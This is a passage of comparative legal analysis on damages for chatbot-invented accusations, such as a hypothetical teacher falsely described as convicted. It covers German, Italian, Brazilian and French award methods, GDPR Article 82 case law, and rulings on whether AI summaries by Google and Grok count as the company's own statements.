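Courts can avoid putting a price on hurt feelings by awarding a hypothetical licence fee. The court asks whether the defendant used the person's name, image or voice commercially and, if so, what the usual fee is. The Bundesgerichtshof applied this test to the Leipzig politician's fallback claim. A fee is due only if an average reader would think the defendant used the name's advertising value to promote a product, or at least to draw attention to one. The flyer promoted a demonstration, and a link to the party's online shop elsewhere on the Telegram page did not change that, so the court held that no fee was due.

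The claimant can base the fee on unjust enrichment, which in German law requires no fault. This makes the method useful to claimants whose image or voice has been imitated with AI, and a Berlin court used it in 2025 for an AI imitation of an actor's voice. It would not help the schoolteacher, because the chatbot did not use her name to sell anything and permission to call her a criminal has no market price.

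A 2008 French case shows that the fee depends little on hurt feelings. After Ryanair used a photograph of President Nicolas Sarkozy and Carla Bruni in an advertisement, a Paris court awarded Bruni, a former professional model, €60,000 and Sarkozy the one euro he had asked for.

Claimants who ask for a symbolic euro usually want a judgment that they were wronged, and a French court cannot award more than the claimant requests. If the claimant asks for full compensation, a deliberately symbolic sum is hard to reconcile with the French principle that damages must cover the whole loss. Spain's Supreme Court has rejected symbolic awards for violations of the right to honour. A euro plus a published judgment might help the teacher more than the sum suggests, since she could show the judgment to parents, but it would not cover her lawyer's fees.

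Courts can take the defendant's profit into account in different ways. In the Caroline case, the Bundesgerichtshof treated it as a reason to raise the award but did not require the publisher to hand over what it had earned. Vacca (2017), in *Das vermögenswerte Persönlichkeitsbild*, therefore discusses higher awards and the surrender of profit separately. A later ruling in the Kohl litigation, on which Ettig (2024) comments, left room for a licence fee but not for a claim to the publisher's profit. Since 2010, Spanish law has let victims claim the profit itself, and Article 1182 of China's Civil Code allows judges to measure financial loss from a violation of personality rights by the defendant's gain.

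All these versions require identifying the profit. A magazine can compare sales of the issue that carried the invented interview with sales of other issues. A chatbot company earns almost nothing from 40 answers about a teacher, and most of its users would have subscribed anyway. The more relevant gain is the money it saved by employing too few people to handle complaints, which is harder to calculate and even harder for one claimant to prove.

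### Why judges rarely punish

Punitive damages exceed the victim's loss in order to punish the defendant. Civil-law courts mostly refuse to award them because punishment belongs to criminal law, which requires stricter proof and penalties fixed in advance. They also object that the victim would receive a windfall. Chambers' *Litigation 2026*, a lawyers' guide, notes that punitive damages would be a complete departure from the French system.

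In practice, the line between compensation and punishment is blurred. The STJ described the award of 130 minimum wages to the girl in the photographs as a reasonable reprimand that should discourage similar conduct. Martins-Costa (2014) argues in *Dano moral à brasileira* that this punitive function is unconstitutional. Her objection has some force against the second stage of the STJ's method, since a defendant's wealth has no bearing on how much the victim suffered. A similar objection applies to the German aim of prevention, although German courts consider it as part of the general estimate.

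France's *LOI n° 2025-391 du 30 avril 2025* (Journal officiel, 2025) added Article 1254 to the Civil Code, creating a civil sanction for businesses and professionals that break their legal or contractual duties. The sanction applies only if the defendant broke the duty deliberately to make an undue gain or saving, and harmed several people in a similar situation. In the ordinary courts, only the public prosecutor can ask for it. The judge sets a sum in proportion to the gravity of the fault and the profit, up to twice the profit for an individual and five times for a company. The money goes to a fund that finances group actions, and insurers may not cover the risk.

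Pernot, Linais and Vitte, in *Litigation 2026*, describe two possible ways to calculate a company's profit from an illegal practice. One starts from the company's accounts for the years of the practice. The other estimates what the company would have earned had it obeyed the law and subtracts that from what it actually earned.

The sanction does not change what a victim receives. It also would not apply in the teacher's case, because she is one person and the company was at most careless. Chambers points out that negligence does not count even if it was profitable. But a company might know that its chatbot regularly invents convictions and leave it unchanged after calculating that a filter would cost more than the complaints. If several people suffered as a result, a prosecutor could argue that the company had deliberately chosen an undue saving, but would have to prove the calculation, presumably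 from internal documents.

### How much awards vary

The Milan sample gives the best picture of Italian awards. Before adjusting for inflation, 48 of the 89 judgments awarded €20,000 or less, while eight awarded more than €50,000. A few large awards raised the average to €26,290, or €30,888 in January 2024 prices. The published breakdown pools all the courts, so it doesn't show whether Rome awarded more than Milan. The cases also differed, so the wide spread of awards doesn't prove that judges disagree.

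A much larger Brazilian survey, Mirna Cianci's statistical study of about 5,000 STJ rulings, records the lowest and highest sums for each common type of case and how often they occur (Migalhas, a legal news site, 2021). Lawyers can use it to find a base sum, but it has the same limitation. The STJ (2009) wrote of "glaring disparities" between Brazilian courts, which it attributed to the subjectivity of the assessment.

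Appeals are better evidence of disagreement because different judges set awards on the same facts. STJ describes a fatal bus accident in which the family's award fell from 1,500 minimum wages to 142 and then rose to 514. A family whose child drowned in a club's pool received nothing at first, then 30,000 reais and finally 220,000. The Leipzig politician's award fell from €10,000 to zero. These cases overstate the typical gap because people appeal when a result looks wrong, but they suggest that any estimate for a new kind of case could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

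### The teacher's claim in figures

The following sums are illustrations, not predictions. They assume that a court has already held the company responsible for the answer and found the violation serious enough to justify compensation.

A German judge might start from €10,000, the sum the first court gave the Leipzig politician, although the appeal makes it a weak precedent. The judge could halve it to €5,000 because only 40 people read the answer and nobody meant to harm the teacher. The judge could then add €3,000, for a total of €8,000, because the answer accused her of violence against a child and the accusation was left standing for 16 days after her notice. If she already has an injunction, the judge might reduce this to €6,000. Another judge might think the injunction sufficient and award nothing. No German court would set out its reasoning as arithmetic, which makes the result difficult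 to challenge.

Under the Milan bands, the alleged crime and the company's fame point to the high band. The small readership, the lack of press attention and the lack of intent point to the slight band. The correction does too, but only weakly, because it came late. A judge could reasonably choose a sum near the lower end of the modest band, say €14,000. If most of the 40 readers were parents at her school, the "significant" local spread would support the medium band and at least €23,498. If the company had corrected the answer on day 6, €5,000 in the slight band would be easier to defend.

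**Brazil.** In the first stage, the judge might start at 20 minimum wages, based on the debtors' register case. In the second stage, the judge could add 20 because falsely reporting a conviction for assaulting a child is far graver than falsely reporting a debt. The judge might then take off 15 for the small readership and add 5 for the company's inaction after notice. The teacher did not contribute to the harm, so that factor changes nothing, and the judge might disregard the company's wealth to avoid punishing the company. The total is 30 minimum wages, or 48,630 reais at the 2026 rate. A judge who started from the 130 minimum wages in the photographs case would have to make very large deductions to reach the same figure.

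### Audience size when every answer is private

Newspaper circulation is public, and the Leipzig politician could say how many people had seen the flyer. But only the company has a chatbot's conversation logs. If it has deleted them, or never searches them for the teacher's name, the court may know of only one reader, the parent who sent her a screenshot.

Even if every answer could be counted, the answers would differ. Suppose 200 people asked about the teacher and 160 received harmless answers. Of the other 40, 25 read that she "was convicted" and 15 that her name "has come up in connection with" an assault. Under the German ambiguity rule, the 15 vaguer answers would probably bring her no compensation, so the award would depend on an audience of 25.

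The small number of readers may still understate the harm. The Milan criteria state expressly that a smaller circulation does not automatically mean less harm, particularly where a local publication reaches the victim's community. The same reasoning would help the teacher if her 40 readers came mostly from around her school. In the company's favour, a private answer does not normally spread by sharing, whereas the Dresden judges had to consider how often people might forward the flyer.

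### Intention when nobody wrote the sentence

German judges consider the defendant's motive, the Milan criteria include the intensity of the author's intention, and the STJ looks at the degree of intention or fault. All three factors favour the company if applied literally to a hallucination, because the model has no motive that a court could weigh and no employee knew of the statement.

It makes more sense to apply the factor to decisions that people made. Someone decided to let the chatbot answer questions about private individuals, how much to test it, and how many staff would read complaints. These choices usually show carelessness at most, so the low end of the scale seems right before the company is notified. After notice, the company knows exactly which sentence is false and whom it harms. If the 40 readers came at an even pace, about 30 came after day 5. A judge could set a separate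 amount for each period and put most of the award on the second, although the ten earlier readers would then count for little. A user who coaxed the system into a false statement is a different case, because that person acted deliberately.

### Repetition

Repeated violations by a newspaper suggest a campaign. The publisher in Caroline's case had pursued her persistently, and the Dresden judges refused to apply the reasoning from that case to the Leipzig flyer because they saw no such persistence. A chatbot that gives the same false answer 40 times has not pursued anyone. Its answers also don't seem like 40 separate decisions to publish, so multiplying the damages for one answer by 40 would exaggerate the wrong. Courts should treat the answers as one continuing violation with one cause, and use their number when assessing its extent.

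Repetition after a warning deserves more weight, as it did in the ginseng case. The chatbot company's fault is somewhat different, since it failed to stop a system, while the tonic maker kept placing advertisements. It would be worse still if the accusation returned a month later because an update had removed the correction, since the company could no longer say that it had lacked a warning or a remedy.

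### Speed of correction

The Milan table treats a correction as a sign of slight gravity, and German judges consider how long a statement remained available. Both approaches suit chatbots, but a court needs to know what a correction would have required. Retraining a model takes a long time, but blocking a name in its output is quick. OpenAI has blocked ChatGPT from producing certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom the chatbot had falsely described as a convicted criminal. A company with such a filter would find it hard to explain a 16-day delay over a claim as serious as the one about the teacher.

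But a filter that stops the chatbot from discussing one particular teacher may make a parent suspicious of her. Like any correction to the chatbot's answers, it doesn't reach the 40 people who have already read the accusation. A judge who lowers the award because the company corrected the answer should therefore ask whether the company also tried to write to those people.

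## Damages under European data protection law

Under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from a breach of the regulation has a right to compensation, in addition to any claim under national personality rights. The regulation covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including false information such as an invented conviction. A claim under Article 82 is easier to establish than a German claim for injury to personality, but courts have mostly awarded much smaller sums for it.

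### What the claimant has to prove

Data protection law seldom led to compensation for non-material damage before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Kohajda and Otta (2025), in *The Court of Justice and Compensation for Non-Material Damage*, note that the previous directive did not mention such damage and that most member states allowed compensation only for financial loss. Awards varied widely among the other states. They ranged from €300 to €800 in Finland and from €1,200 to €12,000 in Poland, while Austria had a ceiling of €20,000.

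Under Article 82 the claimant has to prove an infringement of the regulation, damage, and a causal link between the two. Liability also requires fault, but the law presumes that the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, is at fault. The controller avoids liability only by proving that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. Commentators whom Kohajda and Otta cite think that even a small contribution to the event is enough for liability. Processors, firms that handle data on a controller's behalf, are liable only if they break their own duties under the regulation or depart from the controller's instructions.

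This presumption greatly helps a person harmed by a chatbot, because the company holds the evidence of how it tested its system.

### How the Court of Justice has read Article 82

The Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretation binds national courts, first ruled on Article 82 in May 2023, in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21). The Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people favoured, so that organisations could target their advertising. According to JD Supra, one man who had not consented was offended that the company had inferred that he favoured a particular party, and he asked for €1,000. The case resembles an AI hallucination in that a statistical procedure produced a claim about a man that he rejected.

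The judges held that an infringement alone does not entitle a claimant to compensation, because the claimant must have suffered harm from it. They also held that national law cannot require the harm to reach a certain level of seriousness, because the regulation contains no such threshold, its preamble calls for a broad concept of damage, and different national thresholds would undermine uniform protection. National law determines the amount, provided that it treats these claims no worse than similar domestic ones and does not make them practically impossible to bring.

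Later in 2023, the court ruled on the purpose of damages (C-667/21). A German medical service that assesses whether people are fit for work had reported on one of its own employees. He learned of the report from his doctor and asked a colleague in the IT department to photograph it. According to datenrecht.ch, he sued because he thought another medical service should have done the assessment, so that his colleagues could not access it. *Article 82 GDPR* (2024), by the law firm Houthoff, explains that damages under Article 82 are meant to compensate, not to punish or deter, and that the degree of fault does not affect the amount of non-material damages. The aims of satisfaction and prevention in German law therefore cannot raise an award under Article 82.

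Compensation does not always have to be money. C-507/23, decided in October 2024, concerned a Latvian consumer agency's video about the risks of buying a used car. The main character imitated a real person, who objected. The Supreme Court of Latvia (2025) recounts that a lower court ordered the agency to stop and to apologise publicly, which the man considered too little. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains that an apology can be enough if the victim's earlier situation cannot be restored and the apology fully compensates for the damage. A form e-mail to the teacher would not meet that test, but a letter to the 40 readers admitting that the accusation was invented would come much closer.

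The Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025) helps claimants most. A man had applied for a job at a German bank through a networking site. An employee meant to tell him that the bank could not meet his salary expectations, but sent the message to someone else, who knew him from an earlier job and forwarded it to him. He said he felt humiliated and feared that news of the failed negotiation would spread in his industry. The Darmstadt regional court awarded him €1,000, but the Frankfurt appeal court awarded nothing because it did not regard humiliation as damage.

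The Court of Justice disagreed with the Frankfurt court. It held that feelings such as fear or annoyance over a loss of control, possible misuse or harm to reputation can be non-material damage if the claimant proves that the infringement caused them. The judges also rejected two practices of German courts, adjusting the sum to the gravity of the defendant's fault and reducing it because the claimant has already won an injunction. They reasoned that an injunction prevents future harm but does not repair harm already done. The Munich judges who refused money to the former head of the cybersecurity agency applied the opposite principle on injunctions under the law of personality rights.

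In March 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU limited claims for compensation in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC*. An Austrian resident had subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and soon afterwards asked to see the data it held on him. The optician refused, citing public reports that he systematically made such requests to obtain compensation. The court accepted that uncertainty about whether a company has processed one's data can be damage, but not where the claimant's own conduct was its determining cause. By the same logic, someone who sues after using leading questions to get a chatbot to call him a thief would probably lose, while someone who only typed in his own name out of curiosity should not.

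### From €100 to €3,000

The best-known German figure, about €100, comes from a case about Facebook data. In 2021 strangers published data on roughly 533 million users, which they had scraped by entering random telephone numbers into a feature for finding friends and copying the profiles that matched. In its judgment VI ZR 10/24 of 18 November 2024, the Bundesgerichtshof held that even a brief loss of control over one's data can be damage, without any misuse or proven anxiety. It indicated that around €100 would be acceptable for loss of control alone and that a claimant who proves distress can receive more. Lower courts had already awarded similar sums, and Linklaters mentions €50 in Mannheim and €100 in Freiburg. A Munich court thought people might see such amounts as "symbolic".

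Appeal courts have since gone well beyond that figure in cases over Meta Business Tools, software in other companies' websites and apps that sends data on visitors' activity to Meta. The Munich appeal court considered €750 appropriate in *Ansprüche aufgrund der Nutzung von Drittanbieter-Tools durch Plattformbetreiber* (OLG München, 2025). PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the Jena court awarded €3,000, then the highest award by a German appeal court in these cases. Rolf Albrecht, who writes on IT law, covered four later rulings in *OLG Schleswig* (2026), *OLG Hamm* (2026) and two notes headed *OLG Brandenburg* (2026).

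| Appeal court | Judgment | Award | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | December 2025 | €750 | OLG München |
| Jena | March 2026 | €3,000 | PPC Land |
| Dresden | April 2026 | €1,500 | PPC Land |
| Brandenburg | July 2026 | €500 | Albrecht |
| Brandenburg | August 2026 | €2,000 | Albrecht |
| Hamm | September 2026 | €750 | Albrecht |
| Schleswig | November 2026 | €1,600 | Albrecht |

The median is €1,500, fifteen times the scraping figure. The two Brandenburg awards came from different panels of the same court, three weeks apart, and one is four times the other. Individual users' circumstances may explain some of the difference, but judges do not yet have a shared scale for this harm.

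Courts also disagree about proof. In a press release on tools that report site visits to Meta, the Oberlandesgericht Dresden reasoned that losing control of personal data can create a feeling of total surveillance, which justifies an award even without psychological harm. It did not require users to prove that they had visited a site that reports to Meta. This is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's requirement that claimants prove actual damage. Arpalı, in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non-Material Damages*, warns of a slide towards automatic payment for every breach. Arpalı would ask claimants to identify the protected interest affected and give case-specific reasons why the harm exceeds the ordinary worries of life.

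A false accusation meets Arpalı's test more easily than tracking does, and the award in the nearest precedent was far larger. In May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, announced in a press release that it had found fraud and forgery by the scientist leading a research project at a Greek university. The release did not name her, but it gave enough detail to identify her. Greek courts found her innocent (Wahl, 2025, *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*). In October 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay her €50,000.

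The claimant in the OLAF case had proved much more than the teacher can. *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*, by Latham & Watkins, lists harm to her reputation and dignity, a professorship offer withdrawn with express reference to the allegations, and medically documented illness. The firm, which advises companies, also stresses that the case arose under separate rules for EU institutions, not under Article 82. But the judges also held that newspapers did not break the chain of causation by publishing her full name, and that reasoning should apply equally if a chatbot company blamed a parent for repeating the accusation at the school gate.

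### A false answer as an infringement

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and obliges the controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Chatbot companies warn users that answers may be wrong. In May 2024, a taskforce of European data protection authorities concluded that such warnings help with transparency but do not satisfy the duty of accuracy, because people are likely to take a chatbot's statements about a person as fact. A lawyer quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre made the same point about a "tiny disclaimer" under an otherwise confident answer.

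The company could still argue that it took "every reasonable step", since the duty does not require perfection. A court would have to decide whether the company should have tested answers about private individuals more thoroughly, or had the system decline questions about their criminal records. The company's argument becomes much weaker once the teacher has reported the error.

She may have a simpler claim under Article 10, which allows the processing of data on criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority or where legislation authorises it with safeguards. Whether the company took reasonable steps would not matter. The company could reply that there is no conviction for the data to relate to, but that seems a weak argument, since a false report of a conviction carries the same stigma that Article 10 guards against, and an innocent person deserves no less protection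 from it than a guilty one.

### The controller of an answer

A company that runs its own public chatbot decides what the service is for and how it works, so it is the natural controller of any personal data in its answers. A parent who asks the chatbot a question at home does not make those decisions, and the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity.

When someone other than the developer deploys an AI system, liability depends on which decisions each of them made. A landlord who uses an AI agent to screen tenants decides why it processes applicants' data and is therefore a controller. If the agent writes an e-mail that confuses an applicant with a thief, the applicant can claim against the landlord, even though the landlord did not write it. The developer may be a processor, or a joint controller if it uses the data for its own purposes.

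The Court of Justice's judgment in *Russmedia* (C-492/23, 2 December 2025) makes it harder for AI companies to deny that they are controllers of the personal data in their systems' outputs. An unknown person had placed a false advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The Court held that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its duties under the GDPR. An AI company would find it harder than the marketplace did to deny responsibility, because its own system composes the text.

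### Whether the model stores personal data

Regulators have disagreed about whether a language model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that it does not, because the parameters record relations between fragments of words and hold no entries on people. On that view, rights to correction apply only to the system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, took a more cautious position that December and would treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant.

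The teacher can claim damages without settling this dispute, because showing a reader her name and an invented conviction is processing either way. The dispute does affect what the company has to repair. If the model holds data about her, she can ask the company to change the model; otherwise, a filter on its answers may be enough. When the Austrian campaign group noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

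### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. He has never faced a criminal charge. In a complaint filed for him, noyb (2025) points out that the answer mixed the invented crimes with true details, including his home town and the number of his sons. When Holmen himself complained to OpenAI, it sent a standard reply.

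noyb submitted the complaint to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, alleging a breach of the duty of accuracy. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict the processing of his data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. It does not ask for compensation, which he would have to seek in court.

The complaint names OpenAI's American operating company as the controller and describes the Dublin office as mainly a sales operation. If that is right, the Norwegian authority can decide the case itself, but the Irish authority had taken over as lead regulator by the end of June 2025. In November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending, with no entry after June 2025. The complaint about the date of birth also moved to Ireland and reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

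If Holmen had sued for money, a claim for lost reputation would have had little chance, because nothing indicates that anyone else had seen the answer when he found it. He would have a stronger claim under Article 82. He says he is frightened that someone could read the story and believe it, and after *Quirin* that fear can count as damage if he proves it.

### The teacher's claim under Article 82

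The teacher can sue in the courts of the country where she lives, even if the company is based elsewhere. To show an infringement, she would rely on the duty of accuracy and on Article 10. The company may answer that the GDPR gives controllers a month to respond to a request for correction and that it needed only 16 days. But a month is the outer limit. The regulation requires correction without undue delay, and 16 days is a long time to leave such an accusation in place.

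To prove damage, the claimant would describe her distress and, if she can, bring evidence from a parent or colleague who believed the false answer. She can also rely on her fear of what unknown readers may do with it. To rebut the presumption of fault, the company would have to prove that it was in no way responsible for an answer its system generated. If it warns every user that answers may be false, it can hardly argue that this one was unforeseeable.

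The sum would follow different rules from those for an injury to personality. The judge could not lower it on the ground that nobody meant to harm her or that she already had an injunction. The judge also could not raise it to mark disapproval of the 16 days, but could count the added harm from people reading the accusation in that time. An award of €2,000 to €5,000 seems plausible in Germany, though this is a guess. That is more than most of the tracking awards, because people read something shameful about her, and far less than €50,000, because she has not lost a job or fallen ill. A judge who took the scraping judgment as a starting point could award a few hundred euros.

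A claimant who sues for both a data protection violation and a violation of her personality rights cannot collect twice for the same harm. The data protection claim matters most when the personality rights claim fails. For example, someone whose case falls below the German gravity threshold could still receive a small sum under data protection law.

### Companies and journalists

If an AI summary named a publisher's managing director and accused them of fraud, the director could claim damages under Article 82 of the GDPR, but the company could not because it has no rights under the regulation.

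Article 85 requires member states to exempt journalism from much of the regulation where freedom of expression makes this necessary. They cannot remove the right to compensation itself, but they can lift duties such as accuracy, and breaching a lifted duty is not an infringement that can be compensated. A newspaper that wrongly reported that the teacher had been convicted would therefore face claims mainly under press and personality law.

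In July 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this exemption for journalism in *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB*. A Swedish company let paying customers search a database of criminal judgments. A man convicted in 2011 asked it to erase his data, and when it did not do so promptly, he claimed 300,000 kronor (about €26,000). Swedish law gave the database constitutional protection and left him only the remedies for defamation. The court held that a member state may not limit him to those remedies. It also held that processing counts as journalistic only if it aims to inform the public, follows the profession's ethical rules, involves editing or at least an editorial policy, and comes after someone has checked the facts.

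A chatbot that invents a conviction fails the last condition. A year earlier, the Bundesgerichtshof applied the German exemption to the far-right party's Telegram channel, which might not meet that condition today either. The ruling could also help a teacher in France who has missed the three-month limit for defamation. She could still bring a data protection claim, and the company would have to persuade the court that the short limit applies to that claim too.

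## When an AI output counts as the company's own statement

Under data protection law, the chatbot company is responsible for the conviction its chatbot invented because it decides how its system processes people's data. A claim for injury to honour or reputation instead requires that the sentence legally count as the company's own statement. The company can argue that the words came from other people's web pages, from the user's question, or from nobody. German courts have considered this argument several times since September 2025 and reached different conclusions.

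### Author or intermediary

A newspaper is responsible for an article from the moment it appears, while the operator of an internet forum is usually responsible for a visitor's post only after learning of it and failing to act. German courts make this distinction by classifying a *Störer* (roughly "interferer") as direct or indirect. A direct interferer causes the violation by their own conduct, while an indirect interferer knowingly contributes to somebody else's. A court can issue an injunction against an indirect interferer only if they have breached a duty to check, which normally begins when they receive a notice. An English translation of the judgment in the Munich publishers' case, Munich Regional Court I (2026), translates indirect liability as "vicarious liability". This is misleading for common-law readers, to whom the phrase means an employer's liability for its staff.

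An intermediary can also become answerable as an author by adopting someone else's content. The Bundesgerichtshof considers whether a reasonable average user would conclude that the operator has visibly taken responsibility for the content, and it urges caution before finding this.

This may make a large difference to the teacher's compensation. As an author, the company could owe damages for all 40 readers if it was at fault. As an intermediary, it would owe nothing for the ten or so who saw the accusation before her notice. It might owe nothing for the other 30 either if her notice did not make the violation obvious, because a company cannot tell from an e-mail whether a stranger has a criminal record. She would be wise to attach an official certificate showing that she has none.

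### Autocomplete and search results

In 2013 Germany's Bundesgerichtshof ruled in the case of a businessman whose name Google's autocomplete function had paired with the German words for "fraud" and "Scientology". The court held Google responsible in principle because its own program generated the combinations from earlier users' searches and offered them as suggestions, so Google was not a passive go-between. To limit that responsibility, the court treated the wrong as a failure to prevent harm and held that Google normally has to act only once it learns of a possible violation. When the case returned to the Cologne appeal court in 2014, the judges there banned the Scientology suggestion but refused the businessman monetary compensation.

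The 2018 case concerned ordinary search results. A couple wanted Google to stop listing forum pages on which other people had insulted them. The Bundesgerichtshof held that Google had neither written nor adopted the insults. A search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists and cannot be expected to check each page first. Without search engines, people could not make sensible use of the internet. Google therefore had to act only on a specific notice of a violation that anyone could recognise at first glance.

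In a dispute over AI text, claimants can cite the 2013 ruling's finding that machine-made suggestions are the company's own content, while companies can cite its requirement of notice.

### Grok's reply about Campact

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users on the social network X in public posts from its own account. On 6 August 2025 it answered a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state money. The list included several environmental groups and Campact, which, according to Grok, had a high share of federal funds. Grok cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

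In its order of 23 September 2025, LG Hamburg treated the claim as untrue because xAI had the opportunity to defend it and did not. Under German law, anyone who spreads a factual claim that damages another's reputation has to show that it is true.

The judges dealt with responsibility in two sentences. They said that xAI is responsible for what appears on the account because it operates it, and that it had "in any case" adopted the replies by presenting them there. They left open whether xAI was the author from the start, since adoption was enough for the order.

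The order is a weak precedent. The judges issued it without a hearing or any argument from xAI on whether the funding claim was true, and gave their reasons in nine short paragraphs. It also concerned a public post that was still online, whereas the teacher's 40 readers each saw a private answer. But the reasoning transfers easily to a chatbot on a company's own website, where the company is the only apparent speaker. It would also cover the e-mail that the landlord's AI agent sent to the flat applicant's employer, because it came from the landlord's account.

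### Two publishers against Google

In a case before LG München I, Google contested nearly everything. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 about AI summaries that linked their clients to scams. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They used the form, but on 10 February a search still produced a very similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The summary eventually changed to include a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts.

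Google argued that its search engine merely displayed other people's information automatically, that it was at most an indirect interferer, and that the complaint had not revealed an obvious violation. The judges rejected these arguments on 28 May 2026 and held Google liable as a direct interferer.

They first considered the wording and structure. Google's text answered the search with "Yes", summarised the accusations, listed the typical features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do, instead of showing a list of links with short excerpts. None of the linked pages organised the material in that way.

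The judges gave most weight to claims that did not appear in any source. The summary connected the publishers with unrelated companies and accused them of frequently changing names. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

Yet the ruling covers more than invented claims. Google pointed out that some of the accusations, such as demanding payment twice, resembled complaints on customer review sites. The judges answered that Google had adopted those complaints by putting them into words that the reviews did not contain. This is probably the weakest part of the judgment, because every summary uses new words, and on this reasoning Google would be the author of even the most accurate summary.

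The judges reasoned that Google had control because it had introduced the AI, offered it to the public and was the only party able to influence its algorithms. Google could also compare each summary with its source pages without contacting their authors, so the practical objection that had protected search engines in 2018 did not apply.

The judges also found that people can do without AI summaries, because links already make the mass of information online usable and the summaries add convenience. Google said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but offered no evidence.

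Finally, they argued that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a falsehood that takes some research to disprove. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the accusation. This argument would help the teacher a great deal, since no website says that she was convicted. It is weaker when a summary accurately repeats a newspaper's lie, because the victim can sue the newspaper.

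The judges thought a court might make the duty to check an AI summary depend on a notice, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained both by e-mail and through the form. An author is normally liable even without notice, so the remark fits awkwardly with the rest of the judgment. A company could use it to argue that it owes the teacher nothing for her first ten readers.

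The court rejected the publishers' request to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, because neither summary said so. The judges regarded it as a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves, and a speaker is liable for an implied claim only if the text forces it on the reader. If a chatbot correctly wrote that the teacher left a school soon after a parent complained, some readers would suspect serious misconduct, but under this rule the company would not be liable for that suspicion.

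The Hamburg and Munich decisions are injunctions, and neither court awarded damages. The claimants had used a fast procedure for provisional orders, in which German courts do not normally award compensation.

### Berlin, Frankfurt and the appeal

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took a different view of the same Google feature. A perfume distributor objected that Google's AI texts listed cheap imitations when users asked for "scent twins" of its brands. Under EU trademark law, Google was liable only if it used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and the judges held that it did not. In their view, a reasonable user sees a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content, even if the text does not refer to its sources. They added that Google does not steer what the AI writes, which depends on the third-party pages that match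 the question. The judges did not consider liability for ignoring a notice because the distributor had not argued it.

The law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) treats the two decisions as compatible. The Berlin perfume texts stayed close to the linked pages, while the Munich summaries added accusations and advice. This difference explains the results, but the courts' reasoning still conflicts. The Munich judges held Google responsible because it controls the algorithms, while the Berlin judges found that Google has no determining influence on what they produce. A higher court will have to choose between these views or decide that control means something different in trademark law.

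The Berlin reasoning is of little help to the company in the teacher's case, because no page about a conviction exists for the chatbot to summarise, and a chatbot that answers without searching the web is not presenting third-party results.

Frankfurt's regional court avoided the issue. A group of doctors had objected to an AI summary about penis enlargement surgery, and the court refused their application on 10 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*, the judges found the text "ultimately not false" when read in full. But they thought a false summary might unfairly obstruct other businesses, given Google's dominance in search. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes this as a way for companies to use antitrust law against false AI texts. That route would not help the teacher, who does not run a business that depends on search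 traffic.

Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal against the Munich judgment, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported. Google considers the ruling wrong and says that most of its AI summaries are accurate, but accepts that some miss context or misread web pages, according to Ferra.ru's *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах* (2026), which relays Reuters. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled yet. Its decision cannot be appealed to the Bundesgerichtshof, because German procedure does not allow such appeals in cases about provisional orders. The question can reach that court only through an ordinary lawsuit, perhaps a claim for damages.

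### Why the hosting exemption did not help

Under the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a service that stores information provided by a user is not liable for that information if it does not know the content is illegal and acts promptly once it finds out. In a claim for damages, the service also loses this protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

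Article 6 still allows courts to order a service to stop a violation, so LG München I held that the regulation did not displace the German rules on injunctions. The article's hosting exemption matters much more in a claim for money, where it could rule out compensation for everything that happened before a notice. The Munich judges rejected the exemption because Google had made the statement itself rather than merely hosting it, and that reasoning would also apply to a claim for money.

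Cheng surveys scholars' arguments for bringing chatbots within the exemption. A chatbot stores its users' questions, and its answers result from those questions, so the user arguably provides the answer. The process is also automatic, and the company does not know what each answer contains. Others compare chatbots that search the web with search engines, which the Digital Services Act covers although they fit none of its main categories neatly. Opponents reply that the model supplies the content. Even a platform that hosts its users' posts can lose the exemption if it gives up its neutral role, for instance by promoting some posts.

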